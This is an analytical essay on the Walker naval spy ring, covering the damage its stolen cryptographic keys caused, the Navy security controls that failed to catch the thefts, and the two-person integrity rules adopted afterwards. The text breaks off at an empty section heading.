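Whitworth's prosecutors also emphasised the technical manuals, which contained logic diagrams of the machines. They argued that an opponent with modern computers could have used the diagrams to recreate a machine. This would have removed the need to capture one, even for models that the Americans had never lost.

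The Navy's codebreaking and interception units used different keys, and nobody in the ring had the special clearance for their material, so the NSA thought it unlikely that the Soviets had read those units' communications. But it concluded that the ring had probably compromised SOSUS, the network of undersea listening devices that tracked Soviet submarines.

### Old keys or current ones?

How much the Soviets gained depends partly on whether the keys were still in use when the KGB received them. Walker later claimed that he had sold mostly old key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely. He said the KGB never pressed him for current or future lists and had advised him to avoid future ones. By his account, the KL-47 and KW-37 material was obsolete, and his KW-7 lists for future dates covered only random days.

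The NSA's history partly supports Walker. Johnson describes an operation "built around supplying used KW-7 key", and the fuller release says it was hardly a real-time operation. The schedule also fits his account, since keys delivered in two drops a year would be mostly months old. Advising him to avoid future lists would also make sense if the KGB wanted its best source to last, but Walker's word is the only evidence that it gave this advice.

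But there are good reasons to doubt him. The first list he sold was for the following month. He had access on the *Niagara Falls* to lists for months ahead, and so did Whitworth. On television he had described his thefts very differently, boasting, "If I had access, color it gone." He also had a motive to make his crimes sound smaller. He often denied selling keys for Nestor, the family of voice systems, including the KY-8, that American forces used in Vietnam, before he admitted it.

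Walker could have supplied a useful number of current keys with only two drops a year. If he photographed the key lists for the current month and the next two just before each drop, the two deliveries would cover six months of the year, less the time it took to get the film to Moscow. If he copied only the current month's list, they would cover two months at most, which is close to the figure in Naval History. The number of months probably varied with his post. A supply ship gave him access to more future keys than a headquarters in Norfolk did, but it was also the hardest post from which to reach a drop near Washington.

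### A million messages

The Navy's investigators stated as fact that the stolen keys had compromised at least a million classified messages. Johnson traces the figure to Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1985 and returned to the Soviet Union that November. Yurchenko claimed the KGB had decrypted over a million messages and had "thousands" of people exploiting the material. Johnson adds that nobody has confirmed his claim.

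The fuller NSA release includes a rival account. In 1994 a Russian source who said he had led the effort told the Americans that he had only twenty-five staff, that their daily output was low and that he knew of no other group doing this work. Johnson thought the Soviet bureaucracy might have exploited only a fraction of what it could have read. The source might not have known about every group in a secretive organisation, so his account does not settle the matter either.

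The two accounts conflict less over the number of messages than they seem to. A million messages over the ring's seventeen and a half years is about 156 a day, or six for each of twenty-five people. A small staff could have managed that, since a machine with the right key does the decrypting itself, though 156 a day is hard to call a low output. Even if Yurchenko was right, the Soviets had read only a small part of what the Navy sent. Blum reports that a single aircraft carrier received about 2,500 messages a day in the 1980s, so a million would be 400 days of one carrier's traffic. The Soviets' gain would have depended on which messages they chose to decrypt.

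The Soviets might have been able to read some of these messages without Walker. The NSA had found that the KW-7 and KW-37 could be vulnerable to codebreaking when a circuit carried more than a certain volume of traffic, and the Navy routinely sent six times that volume. The NSA had no evidence that the Soviets had broken in this way, but it was worried enough to design a modification before it knew about Walker.

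### The damage, according to Washington and the KGB

American officials did not agree on the scale of the loss. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, called it "very serious" but "not catastrophic" on 12 June 1985, three weeks after the arrests and months before Walker agreed to describe what he had sold. Later assessments were more severe. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare from information on weapons, sensors, tactics, training and readiness. Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, said that no sentence could atone for the "unprecedented damage and treachery".

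The strongest claims about the damage came from Whitworth's trial. An expert witness said it could "significantly, if not irrevocably" tilt the strategic balance on which the nation's survival depended, and the prosecutor, William Farmer, said it had probably altered that balance. Both statements supported the case for a conviction. Johnson had less reason to exaggerate, but he still concluded in the fuller release that, in the long run, this was almost certainly the most lucrative espionage operation the Soviets ever had.

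Solomatin told his interviewer that the Soviets had read American cables for seventeen years and "knew everything". This claim is less convincing than his account of how the material was used, because he had worked outside the directorate that did the decrypting and had built much of his career on the case. He said that a list of Russians spying for the United States, like the one the CIA officer Aldrich Ames later sold, can be used only once, while Walker's material kept arriving and helped the KGB "to understand and study how your military actually thinks". Solomatin valued it most for what it revealed about missile submarines, which he considered the main part of the American nuclear force. Kalugin called the Walker case by far the most spectacular spy case he had handled in the United States.

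The two KGB officers disagreed about how much Walker's intelligence had helped North Vietnam. Walker had served in the war zone on the *Niagara Falls*, and Kalugin maintained that what he supplied had helped the North Vietnamese. Some observers say that Moscow gave Hanoi data that let it anticipate B-52 strikes and naval air operations. Solomatin, who later helped decide what the KGB shared with its allies, said that Hanoi received little, and only in the most general terms, because detailed warnings might have exposed the source. *Naval History* finds this reasoning inescapable, since the CIA would have done the same. Even if the KGB shared little, the Soviets could have read the messages themselves, and Walker's admission about the Nestor keys makes it more likely that they could follow some of the war as it was fought.

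## Which controls were in force, and why did they miss the thefts?

On 25 June 1985, five weeks after John Walker's arrest, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger appointed the DoD Security Review Commission to look for weaknesses in the department's security rules. Richard Stilwell, a retired Army general, chaired it, and its members included the heads of the NSA and naval intelligence. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the commission's November report, is the best account of how well people followed the rules before the arrests, but it covers a department with 2.6 million cleared people, not just Navy radio rooms. Many of its recommendations addressed weaknesses that recent spy cases had exposed, but the commissioners did not cite those cases as the basis for any particular recommendation because they feared harming the prosecutions. The 1964 and 1971 Navy training manuals for radiomen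 better show what the service expected in the rooms where Walker worked.

### Clearance and reinvestigation

Clearances were meant to keep untrustworthy people away from secrets. In 1971 the U.S. Navy used a National Agency Check, which searched government files for anything discreditable, and a Background Investigation, which covered a man's loyalty, integrity and reputation. In 1985 a Secret clearance still required only the file check. Only a Top Secret clearance normally involved field investigators, and the process took 90 days on average. In 1984 the department's own components refused only 2.5 percent of first-time applicants, and the office that judged contractors' employees refused 0.2 percent.

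The Commission thought a person was more likely to turn spy after getting a clearance, as Walker did, than before, but the department spent little on reinvestigating people who already had one. It did not require a full reinvestigation every five years for Top Secret clearances until 1983. About 700,000 people came under that rule and a parallel one for intelligence material, which meant 140,000 investigations a year, but investigators were completing roughly 27,000. Walker had retired seven years before the rule began, and Whitworth left the Navy in the year it took effect.

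Walker did face some sort of renewal around 1970, because he forged the papers for it. According to the website Station HYPO, he wanted to avoid an FBI background check. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's dates, though the Navy may have had its own renewal requirement. Either way, his rubber stamp could have worked only if nobody compared the paper in his file with the records of the office that had supposedly issued it. The Navy did check its key lists against a second set of records.

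Between investigations, the department relied on commanders and supervisors to report anything that cast doubt on a subordinate's fitness for a clearance. They reported very little, and only about 4 percent of cleared contractors had sent in such information. Commanders did not want to damage a man's reputation or the unit's morale, and many did not see what his conduct meant for security. The Commission found that in virtually every recent espionage case, the commander had known of behaviour that could have led to the spy's detection. People lower down could formally report a colleague only through their own superiors, which discouraged them from reporting.

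The department made little use of the polygraph. Before 1985, only the NSA and, from 1981, one sensitive Air Force project required people to take the test to keep their access. The commissioners called it the only investigative tool that might have prevented the recent cases or exposed them earlier. That was a confident claim, because the department had not yet finished its trial of the method, which Congress had limited to 3,500 examinations.

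### The special authorisation for cryptographic work

Until 1975, people who handled cryptographic material needed a special authorisation on top of their clearance. They signed a statement acknowledging their responsibility for the material, and custodians had a separate designation. The department ended the programme that year because it covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to achieve too little to justify the paperwork. By 1985, people did not have to meet any special eligibility criteria to handle this material, which the DoD Security Review Commission considered of "transcendent importance to an adversary".

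The end of the programme does not explain the thefts. Walker had been selling keys for more than seven years while it was in force, and having already sold a key list to the KGB, he would not have balked at signing a statement. Whitworth seems to have first stolen material in June 1975, so he is the only member of the ring the change might have affected, and nothing in his letters suggests that signing a statement would have stopped him.

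Ships had a narrower control. In 1971 the commanding officer designated in writing who could encrypt and decrypt messages. This limited how many people could enter the room where the work took place, but Walker and Whitworth were the kind of specialists a commanding officer would have put on the list.

### The man inside the locked room

A ship's cryptocenter, which held its cipher machines and key lists, had one door, normally locked, with a list of authorised people posted on it. The crew passed messages in and out through a slot. *Communication Security*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's 1964 manual, put the cryptocenter in the strictest of three grades of security area. These measures kept out unauthorised sailors, but they also gave privacy to whoever was inside.

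The Navy used a points system to decide whether a storage place was secure enough for the papers in it. The 1964 chapter works through the example of a ship that keeps plain-language copies of its encrypted messages in a safe in the cryptocenter.

| Protection | Points |
|---|---|
| Shelter aboard a commissioned ship | 15 |
| Heavy steel safe | 30 |
| Guard at the safe (the cryptographer on watch) | 35 |
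| System controlling who may reach the safe | 5 |
| **Total** | **85** |

A score of 85 was enough for everything except the most sensitive grade of Secret papers and the two most sensitive grades of Top Secret. The largest part of that score, 35 points, came from the presence of one cryptographer, which counted for more than the safe. If he was the thief, his presence gave no protection. Neither did the safe, since he could open it, or the access system, since his name was on the list.

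The 1971 manual gives the same example with a cheaper container, a metal one with a key lock, and also counts the cryptographer on watch as the guard.

The Navy did appoint people to supervise the custodian. He answered to the commanding officer, and each ship also had a cryptosecurity officer who trained the operators and advised the captain on protecting the material. But only the largest ships had a full-time cryptosecurity officer. On most ships the job was a side duty for a watch officer, another communicator or the custodian himself, so the person supervising the custodian could be the custodian. In a small command the communication officer usually took it on, and he might also be the custodian.

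Walker and later Whitworth had charge of the keys on the *Niagara Falls*. Their captains and auditors from outside the ship could inspect the safe and read the records, but they would have found nothing wrong, because photographing a key list doesn't affect the accounts.

### Did a two-person rule cover keys?

Before the arrests, the Navy seems to have had no general rule requiring two people to be present with a key. The worked example is strong evidence of this, because a service that required two people at the safe is unlikely to have told trainees that one person was an adequate guard. The 1964 chapter's instructions on handling and storage never require a second person. They require the user to keep cryptographic material guarded, cover it when it is not in use, and spin the dial of the safe three times when locking up.

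After Walker's arrest, cryptographic material required two-person control, which became "a scheduling nightmare", according to a retired Navy cryptologist who signed himself Boyd. He was commenting on Schneier (2005), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier. This is one man's memory twenty years later, but it fits the Stilwell report. In November 1985 the commissioners were still recommending a general policy against working alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored.

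The NSA may have required two people for a few exceptionally sensitive keys, since a manual for junior radiomen would not describe every special rule. There is no sign that it did so for the KW-7 and KW-37 lists that the ring sold. Two people checked the keys together at certain times, such as a change of watch or an inventory, to confirm that each item was present. Between those checks, a man could be alone with the material for hours.

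### Copying and carrying out

The Navy limited the copying of Top Secret papers, and by 1985 it required the originator's approval. It had no such rule for Secret and Confidential papers. The limits were meant to stop offices from making spare copies that nobody tracked, and they depended on people asking first. Walker photocopied his first key list at the Norfolk headquarters without asking. Thomas Moorer, a retired admiral, told Time (*Why the Ship of State Leaks*) that numbering documents did not protect them from being photocopied, since "it is easy to slip one out over lunch and copy it quickly".

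The commissioners wanted tighter control of copying machines, but Walker usually used his own Minox, a pocket camera that nobody could keep locked or post a clerk beside. The rule against copying key lists applied to him throughout, but enforcing it would have required someone to see him do it.

Exit searches might have caught the film or the papers. The DoD Security Review Commission found no overall policy on searching people who entered or left military installations, although some installations did search them. In San Diego, Walker had to carry material from the school's library past several Marine checkpoints. At Norfolk, his courier status gave him an excuse for carrying papers if a guard checked his briefcase.

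Searches would have threatened some members of the ring more than others. Michael Walker had about 15 pounds of documents hidden near his bunk, and Whitworth walked off the *Enterprise* with a foot-high stack, so even a cursory bag check would have put both at risk. A month of keys fit on a few frames of film, which were much easier to hide. To find the keys, guards would have had to search the clothing of hundreds of sailors going ashore and develop any film they found.

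Innocent people also took papers out. *Naval Intelligence*, a Navy training text, mentions a chief petty officer who brought classified material home to study and then faced a possible espionage charge.

### Witnesses to destruction

In 1985, two witnesses had to sign a certificate when someone destroyed Top Secret information. Secret papers needed only one witness, and a component could waive the certificate if operations required it. The Commission found that many parts of the department did not follow or enforce these rules. That finding concerns classified papers in general, and keys had their own rules. The Commission's report has no figures for how often people skipped a witness.

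This failure probably made little difference to the key thefts. Walker and Whitworth usually photographed expired lists before they were destroyed, so even two attentive witnesses would have correctly certified the destruction.

Lax destruction procedures mattered far more in Michael's case. He took documents awaiting destruction aboard the *Nimitz*, and a witness who checked each one against a list before it was burned might have noticed any that were missing.

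Enforcement was weak throughout the system. The commissioners wrote that people often broke security regulations, but their superiors usually reported only serious cases, investigated few of those and punished fewer still. The department also generally ignored the principle that a cleared person should see only what his job requires. However, a custodian's job required access to every list in his safe, so even strict enforcement of that principle would not have reduced Walker's access on the *Niagara Falls*.

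### Heath's thesis and its critics

In a 2005 master's thesis at the Army's staff college, US Army Major Laura Heath tried to explain the failure as a whole, asking why the system was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". According to her abstract, reprinted in Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis* (2005), she studied only the Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. She covered the years from 1967 to about 1975, while Walker was still in uniform, and left out what the other members of the ring took. Any weakness she found was therefore one that a lone insider had been able to use.

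Heath concluded that the system's design made such a theft effectively impossible to detect or prevent. Personnel investigations were cursory, often late and guided by hunches. Far too many people had access to the keys. Audits were "incapable, even in theory" of detecting illicit copies, and responsibility was split among so many organisations that gaps opened between them.

Her point about audits holds however diligent the auditors were, because it follows from the arithmetic of custody accounting. But her claim that prevention was impossible goes further than the evidence supports. Requiring two people to be present at the safe was a change in procedure, which the Navy made after 1985 without first replacing its machines.

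Several Navy veterans criticized Heath's thesis in the comments under Schneier's post because he had named the KW-7 as the machine that protected the fleet broadcast. They included an electronics technician who had maintained the machines and a radioman who had worked on the broadcast circuits. The broadcast went one way, from shore stations to ships that did not acknowledge receipt. A KWT-37 encrypted it ashore, and a KWR-37 on each ship decrypted it. The KW-7 handled two-way teleprinter links between ships or between ship and shore.

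They were right about the machine. The NSA's history also describes the fleet broadcasts as KW-37 traffic. The mistake is embarrassing in a thesis on that broadcast, and it weakens anything Heath inferred from the form of the KW-7's keys or the way operators set them.

Her main argument still holds because Walker sold keys for both machines, as one of the critics conceded. The radioman also acknowledged that she might have been right about the weaknesses in key distribution. Another commenter, who had read the whole thesis, pointed out that her analysis depended on only one technical fact about the KW-7, the physical format of its keys.

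Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy wrote in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997) that the NSA's procedures for handling keys and machines would have protected them adequately if everyone had followed them everywhere. This is true of Walker's forged renewal, which a proper check would have exposed. It is much less convincing for the keys. Walker could have obeyed every rule about signing for, counting and destroying a key list and still have sold a copy. Copying was banned, but no one could enforce the ban against a man alone.

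### Why nobody worked it out from Soviet behaviour

The Navy might still have discovered the leak by watching the Soviet Union. Smith lists several signs. Soviet intelligence ships began turning up at the right place and time to observe American exercises and weapons tests. The Soviets reacted with surprising calm to American naval operations near their coasts. Their ships, submarines and aircraft also improved much faster than American analysts had predicted.

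Richard Haver, an experienced analyst who became deputy director of naval intelligence, saw signs from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have. He sometimes wondered privately whether American communications were secure, but he had no proof that they weren't. When officials investigated a suspected leak, they usually blamed careless talk in public places, or patterns in supplies and movements that a Soviet analyst could have pieced together.

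Smith compared this with the German navy's failure in the Second World War to realise that Britain was reading its messages, which were encrypted with a machine called Enigma. The Poles had given British codebreakers at Bletchley Park an Enigma in August 1939. Captured ships and submarines supplied more equipment and settings, including a complete naval machine from the submarine U-110 in May 1941. "Ultra" was the code word for the resulting intelligence.

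An earlier version of Smith's article, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1989, describes the warnings that Admiral Karl Doenitz, the German submarine commander, received and misread. From late 1941, German codebreakers were reading British naval messages and could tell him where the Atlantic convoys were. His submarines went there and found nothing, because the British were using Ultra to steer the convoys around them.

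Doenitz thought this could not be chance and asked whether the enemy was reading his signals. The head of the Naval Intelligence Service had the ciphers checked repeatedly and assured him each time that nobody could break them. The Germans suspected spies in occupied France, tightened security around the submarine bases, and sent operational information to fewer people.

Early in 1942 the Germans introduced a modified Enigma and a new key for the submarines, and the British could not read the submarines' messages for about ten months. This seems to have been a routine improvement planned before Doenitz became suspicious. After the British broke the new key in December, Allied forces attacked German tanker submarines at their refuelling points, and the Germans again looked for spies. When the war ended, Doenitz still did not know that the British had been reading the messages.

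The British, in the same position, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading their convoy messages and changed the cipher in June 1943. This may have been easier for them because they were reading German messages at the time and could look for their own information in them.

Smith's explanations for the German and American failures run closely parallel.

| | German navy | US Navy |
|---|---|---|
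| Reason to trust the ciphers | German codebreakers had struggled with British codes early in the war and expected the Allies to struggle too | The NSA judged the main machines safe from codebreaking |
| Other explanations for a leak | Spies, air reconnaissance, radar, radio direction finding | Careless talk, insecure telephones, visible patterns of activity |
| Who assessed the risk | The service that ran the ciphers | The agency that had approved the machines and the rules for keys |
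| Enemy's efforts to hide it | A cover story for each operation, and few people in the secret | Probably careful use of the material, and few people in the secret |
| Cost of a new system | New ciphers for all German forces in wartime | New machines for a worldwide navy |

Smith thought the deepest cause was psychological in both cases, and quoted a historian on the Germans: "They believed it was absolutely secure because they wanted to believe it was secure." He had no direct evidence that officials at the NSA or in the Navy thought this way. He had better grounds for his more practical point that, in each country, the organisation investigating a suspected leak had vouched for the system under suspicion, and so had a motive to rule out every other explanation first.

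The Enigma and KW-7 cases differ in what an investigation would have found. A thorough test could have shown the Germans that Enigma was breakable, since the British were already breaking it. The same test of the KW-7 might have reassured the Navy, because the Soviets were buying the keys and didn't need a flaw in the machine. German officials looked for spies, although the fault was largely in their cipher. The Americans did have a spy to find, but they usually looked for careless talk.

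The warning signs also look clearer now than they could have at the time. Smith judged that many of the messages were probably months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them. Soviet designers could learn about American weapons from an old message, but the Soviets could rarely use one to put an intelligence ship in the right place on the right day unless it contained a schedule or revealed a habit. Either the Soviets had more current keys than Smith supposed, or some of the ships were there for other reasons.

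Smith's example from Vietnam is equally uncertain. American commandos raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam to free prisoners of war and found it empty. Smith wondered whether Moscow had read about the plan and warned Hanoi, but he noted that Moscow might not have risked such a source and that North Vietnam had its own intelligence.

The Navy believed it could tolerate the loss of cipher machines as long as the enemy didn't have the keys, and this made the leak harder to see. A sample destruction plan in the 1964 manual, written for the destroyer escort *Joseph K. Taussig*, called for destroying key lists before cipher machines because the enemy must never get the keys. On that principle, the Navy could tolerate the loss of the *Pueblo*'s KW-7s and Joseph Helmich's sale of technical details. The principle was sound, but the Navy could confirm only that no key list was missing, and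 it treated that as proof that nobody else had the keys.

Replacing cipher systems throughout the Navy on a suspicion would have been expensive and a huge job, and Smith thought nobody could have justified it without hard evidence, which the Soviets had every reason to withhold. It would also have failed while Walker and Whitworth remained in place, because they would have received the new keys through normal channels and could have sold those too.

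## What does two-person integrity require?

John Walker and Jerry Whitworth could copy keys because they were allowed to open the safe alone. Two-person integrity (TPI) requires a second person to be present when anyone opens a safe holding Top Secret keys.

### When the rule began

In November 1985 the DoD Security Review Commission recommended several steps toward two-person integrity. To improve control of copying machines, it suggested having designated clerks do all the copying, locking the copying rooms, or requiring a second person whenever anyone copied classified papers. An office could therefore comply without having a second person present. The commission also proposed a ban on working alone with Top Secret material, but the head of each component could grant waivers. For cryptography, it proposed a new access programme to replace the one the department had ended in 1975, but not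 a two-person rule specifically for keys.

That rule seems to have come from the national committee that set communications security (COMSEC) policy. *An Inventory of Standards Affecting Security* (1995), compiled by the DCI Center for Security Evaluation, an office under the Director of Central Intelligence, lists the committee's Instruction 4005, "Control of TOP SECRET Keying Material", issued on 17 July 1987. It also lists an earlier instruction with the same number, dated 12 October 1979, on safeguarding COMSEC material in general. The compilers noted when one instruction had replaced another and noted no replacement here, so the 1987 instruction probably added special protection for Top Secret keys to the general rules.

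The list of titles doesn't prove that this was the first order to require two people, but other evidence points to the same period. In their research paper *The Communications Security Material System*, Dillon, Fox and colleagues (1992) wrote that the Navy introduced TPI after the Walker case came to light, and that its earlier rules had let one person have access alone. They were three Marine captains and an Army captain at the Marine Corps' school for communication officers. By 1988 the department's rules for contractors also required two people to receive a Top Secret key. The date of the Navy's own first order is uncertain, but it may have been before July 1987.

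The committee later became the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which has its own Instruction 4005. The U.S. Army's *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material* (2012) applies that instruction to soldiers. The edition that applies in 2026 is harder to establish. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a policy guide from a Pentagon information centre, lists the neighbouring CNSS instructions on destroying COMSEC material and on the officials who control it. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) reproduces a Defense Department inspection checklist of June 2026 that cites the CNSS policy on safeguarding COMSEC material, an NSA manual and a departmental instruction of January 2021. The national system of COMSEC rules was therefore still operating in mid-2026, and there is no sign that the government has dropped the two-person requirement.

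The U.S. Navy's 2017 manual and the U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) describe how the rule works day to day. Either service may have changed its procedures since.

### What counts as two people

The U.S. Navy defines two-person integrity (TPI) as a system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from having access to a key alone. It requires at least two authorised people, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task they are doing. While they handle a key, they must keep each other and the key in constant view. When nobody is handling the key, it must be in a vault or safe that no single person can open.

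The second person therefore has to understand the job. A guard who had never seen a key change could watch a radioman slip a strip of key tape into his pocket and assume this was normal. The definition also reverses the Navy's old idea of protection, which counted one cryptographer on watch as the guard for a safe. Under TPI, that cryptographer would commit a reportable violation if he opened the safe alone and took out a Top Secret key.

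A no-lone zone is a weaker control than TPI because it governs only who is in a room. The U.S. Air Force required two authorised people in the common area around a machine that held a Top Secret key in physical form, and in places where people produced such keys. Two operators at opposite ends of a radio room would meet this requirement. They would violate TPI if one of them opened the safe or changed the key while the other was busy with messages, because TPI requires both to take part in handling and safeguarding the key. The Air Force accepted a no-lone zone while the machine was running but always required TPI when someone loaded a new key.

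A similar practice for nuclear weapons is called two-person control. At least two qualified people must keep constant watch over material such as sealed authenticators, which let a crew check that a nuclear order is genuine, and permissive action links, coded devices that block unauthorised use of a weapon. The U.S. Navy leaves the rules for sealed authenticators to a separate instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the U.S. Air Force excludes both kinds of material from its TPI rules. The main fear with keys is that one person might make a copy, rather than carry out or block an act as with nuclear weapons.

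### Opening the safe

Suppose a Navy shore station holds Top Secret keys for several radio circuits. Its account manager (the modern title for a custodian) and the alternates divide into two groups. One group knows combination A to the safe, the other knows combination B, and nobody may know both. With four people, each group has two members, so the station can still open the safe when one person is ill. According to Dillon and colleagues, every Marine Corps account had to have at least four custodians in 1992.

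The safe may need only one lock, because the U.S. Navy approves an electronic combination lock that can be set to require two different combinations. A station can also keep a locked safe inside a locked vault. In 1997 the Air Force still described safes with two separate dial locks, and it required a written list of the people who knew each combination. Staff keep a separate log of openings and closings for each combination, so the two logs should match.

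Once an A holder and a B holder have opened the safe, someone who knows neither combination can take over as the second person. The Navy allows any cleared person with access to the keys, such as the account's clerk, to stay with the manager and help lock up afterwards. This makes staffing easier, but the manager may then spend much of the time the safe is open with a junior colleague who answers to him.

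### Receiving a key

If an account handles Top Secret keys, two people must sign for packages from the military courier. The second can be someone from a unit that uses the keys. A second person without written authority to handle keys may accompany the sealed package but may not help open it, check the contents or sign for them. The two people who sign are responsible for maintaining two-person integrity until they have locked the keys away.

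In 1997 the Air Force relied more on packaging. One person with the right clearance who had joined the cryptographic access programme could carry a Top Secret key across a base if it was still in the NSA's protective packaging. On arrival, a second person inspected the packaging for tampering and recorded the inspection on the receipt. Strips of key tape still inside their plastic canister also counted as packaged, and could go into an ordinary approved safe. A second person can stop someone from opening a package, whereas a broken seal only shows afterwards that it was opened.

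The U.S. Air Force also limited how many future keys a unit held. It normally issued no more than a month's supply, and no earlier than ten working days before the keys took effect. A unit with an active mission could draw up to 120 days' worth.

### Loading and locking the machine

Two people must be present when someone loads an unencrypted Top Secret key into a cipher machine or removes one. By 2017 many keys were electronic, and a sailor might carry one from the account's computer to the machine in a fill device, a portable unit that stores keys. The U.S. Navy treats a fill device holding an unencrypted Top Secret key like a printed key list. It also applies TPI to an empty device in a room where the device could extract a key from a running machine, since someone could use it to copy the key, as Walker did with his camera. On newer devices, a removable token unlocks the stored keys.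 If the staff remove the token and lock it up separately, the device no longer needs two-person storage.

One operator may generate a Top Secret key on the account's computer. The computer records what each operator does and will not output the key unencrypted until a second authorised person takes part. The equipment enforces the two-person rule at this step and at the safe, but only the two people present can enforce it while a printed key is out of the safe.

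Two people do not have to sit beside the machine until the next key change. If it allows someone to extract the key, the Navy accepts several ways of guarding it:

- a metal cage with two approved locks
- bars across the opening where the key goes in, also with two locks
- two locks on the door of the room
- a video system that lets someone watch the machine constantly

A push-button lock on the door does not count, because the Navy regards it only as access control. Sailors may not attach the bars to the machine, since that would be an unauthorised modification. If they use padlocks, each padlock must have its own key, and no master key may exist. Each watch passes the keys to the next on an inventory, and the keys may not leave the room.

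With the machine locked in this way, one operator can work a circuit alone all night and read its messages, but he should not be able to get at the cryptographic key. The arrangement fails if he holds the keys to both padlocks.

### Destroying a key

The Navy now gives users 12 hours to destroy a superseded key, down from 72 in Walker's time, which leaves less time to copy it. In a place without a continuous watch, they must destroy it when they next open the safe. TPI applies until the key is destroyed.

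The U.S. Air Force required the two people to check the pages before starting and to destroy the key separately from other classified waste. If they burned it, only white ash could remain. They then had to inspect the shredder or incinerator and the area around it for stray pieces before both signed the report. These steps made it harder for a witness to sign for a destruction he had not watched, although two people could still agree to sign a false report.

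The Air Force relaxed these rules in the field and in emergencies. The person destroying the material could then use a witness without the proper clearance, who might examine only the front cover. Such a witness could confirm that a booklet with the right cover had gone into the fire, but not that all its pages were inside. Some aircrews did not have to return any record. They signed in advance that they understood the rules, and the issuing office presumed they had destroyed the keys.

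### Changing combinations

Anyone who learned both combinations to a two-person safe could open it alone, so the U.S. Navy forbids any one person to change both combinations or to test both new ones. A locksmith may prepare the lock, but someone authorised to know the combination must choose and enter it.

The Navy requires a combination to be changed at least every two years, after a repair or possible compromise, and usually when someone who knew it leaves. In 1971 the interval for safes with cryptographic material was six months, so this rule has become looser. A leaked combination may matter less now that a thief also needs the second one.

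Staff must also keep a written record of the combinations for emergencies. They wrap each combination in aluminium foil, presumably so that nobody can read it through the paper, and seal it in its own envelope. They store the envelopes in a different safe, which may have only one lock and may hold both A and B, so one person who could open it could learn both. A monthly inspection for signs of tampering is the safeguard, but it might come several weeks after a theft.

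### Emergencies and incidents

In an emergency, a commanding officer can order staff to open any safe, even if the people who know the combinations are away, but at least two people must be present. Those responsible for the safe must immediately count everything in it and change the combinations as soon as possible. The U.S. Air Force told units not to delay firefighters at the door during a fire. Staff identified the firefighters so that they could later swear an oath covering anything secret they had seen by accident.

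The U.S. Navy requires a report of any loss of two-person integrity (TPI). If one person learns both combinations outside an emergency, the staff must change both, inventory the contents and report a physical incident. The Air Force required reports of breaches of TPI or no-lone zones, including cases in which someone outside the access programme handled a Top Secret key alone without a waiver.

Staff have to report a breach of two-person integrity (TPI) even if no key is missing and nobody has evidence of a copy. If someone spends twenty minutes alone with a key list, custody accounting doesn't record it, but it counts as an incident under TPI. The people responsible for the key can then decide whether to replace it early. This depends on someone noticing the breach and being willing to report it.

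### What the rule leaves out

The U.S. Navy does not require TPI for keys classified Secret or below, unless a higher command or local policy does. A ship may keep Secret keys in a steel filing cabinet with a lock bar and a single combination padlock. One authorised person can open the cabinet, take out a key list and photograph it without breaking the two-person rule.

The Navy's first version of TPI may have covered more than Top Secret keys. In 1992, Dillon and colleagues described TPI as a measure to prevent anyone from getting access alone to "classified" keying material or to cryptographic maintenance manuals, and did not mention a Top Secret limit. They may have been imprecise, since the 1987 national instruction was about Top Secret keys.

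The rule does not cover ordinary message traffic either. A message becomes an ordinary classified document once a machine has decrypted it. *Security Checks*, a page from a Navy training manual, has a rule much like the one the Commission proposed, under which staff may not normally work alone in areas that contain Top Secret information. The word "normally" allows exceptions, and even a strict version would not stop one person from copying a Secret message in an office.

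There are further exceptions for keys that are Top Secret:

| Situation | Navy, 2017 | Air Force, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the field | Exempt only while on operations or tactical exercises | Exempt, but users must belong to the access programme |
| Aircraft | No second person needed while loading a key in the aircraft | No specific TPI exemption |
| Senior commanders' communicators | Exempt when deployed away from headquarters | No specific TPI exemption |
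| Keys made locally | Two people needed to generate or issue an unencrypted key | Exempt if for immediate use |

These exceptions are based more on practical need than on risk. A unit in the field is short of people and safes, but it may also be the most likely to lose its keys.

Encryption exempts some keys from the rule. The Navy treats keys stored on the account's computer as unclassified because the computer holds them only in encrypted form. The strictest controls apply when a key is in a form that a person or device could copy and use.

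### The access programme

The new access programme took longer to introduce than the two-person rule. The Commission had wanted it "without delay", but the national policy on access to classified cryptographic information is dated 19 December 1988. The Department of Defense's *Access to Classified Cryptographic Information* (1991) applied it across the department on 20 February 1991, more than five years after the Commission's report. The department issued a later version in November 2007, and CNSS has reissued the national policy.

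The programme is wider than TPI because it covers Secret keys as well as Top Secret ones, along with maintenance manuals, drawings and software that reveal how a classified cipher works. The 1991 directive applied to custodians, technicians, and people who made keys, loaded machines, or prepared or decoded nuclear control orders. It did not apply to operators who only used machines that someone else had loaded.

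Each person had to be a US citizen with a suitable clearance and a need for access. An official briefed them on why cryptographic information was sensitive, how foreign intelligence services might approach them, and why they must report a suspected compromise at once. They then signed a certificate accepting their obligations and the criminal penalties for disclosure. They also agreed to report foreign travel and contacts with foreign citizens.

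In the certificate, he acknowledged that he might have to take a polygraph test. The examiner could ask only about espionage, sabotage, unauthorised disclosure and unreported foreign contacts. If he refused to sign, the briefing stopped and he could not have access, but the Department of Defense did not punish him.

The old programme had also required a signature. The possibility of a polygraph test was new, but how well it deterred people depended on how likely a test was. In 1985 Congress agreed to 7,000 tests of this kind for the whole department in the 1987 fiscal year, far fewer than the number of people in the old programme. The 1991 directive required each component to run a polygraph programme to support the new rules but set no minimum number of tests.

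The access programme also replaces the second person when TPI does not apply, though its briefing and signature are a weak substitute for someone watching. The U.S. Air Force could waive TPI to let someone handle Top Secret keys alone, but everyone concerned had to join the programme first. The Air Force told units to consider new work schedules before asking for a waiver.

### What it costs

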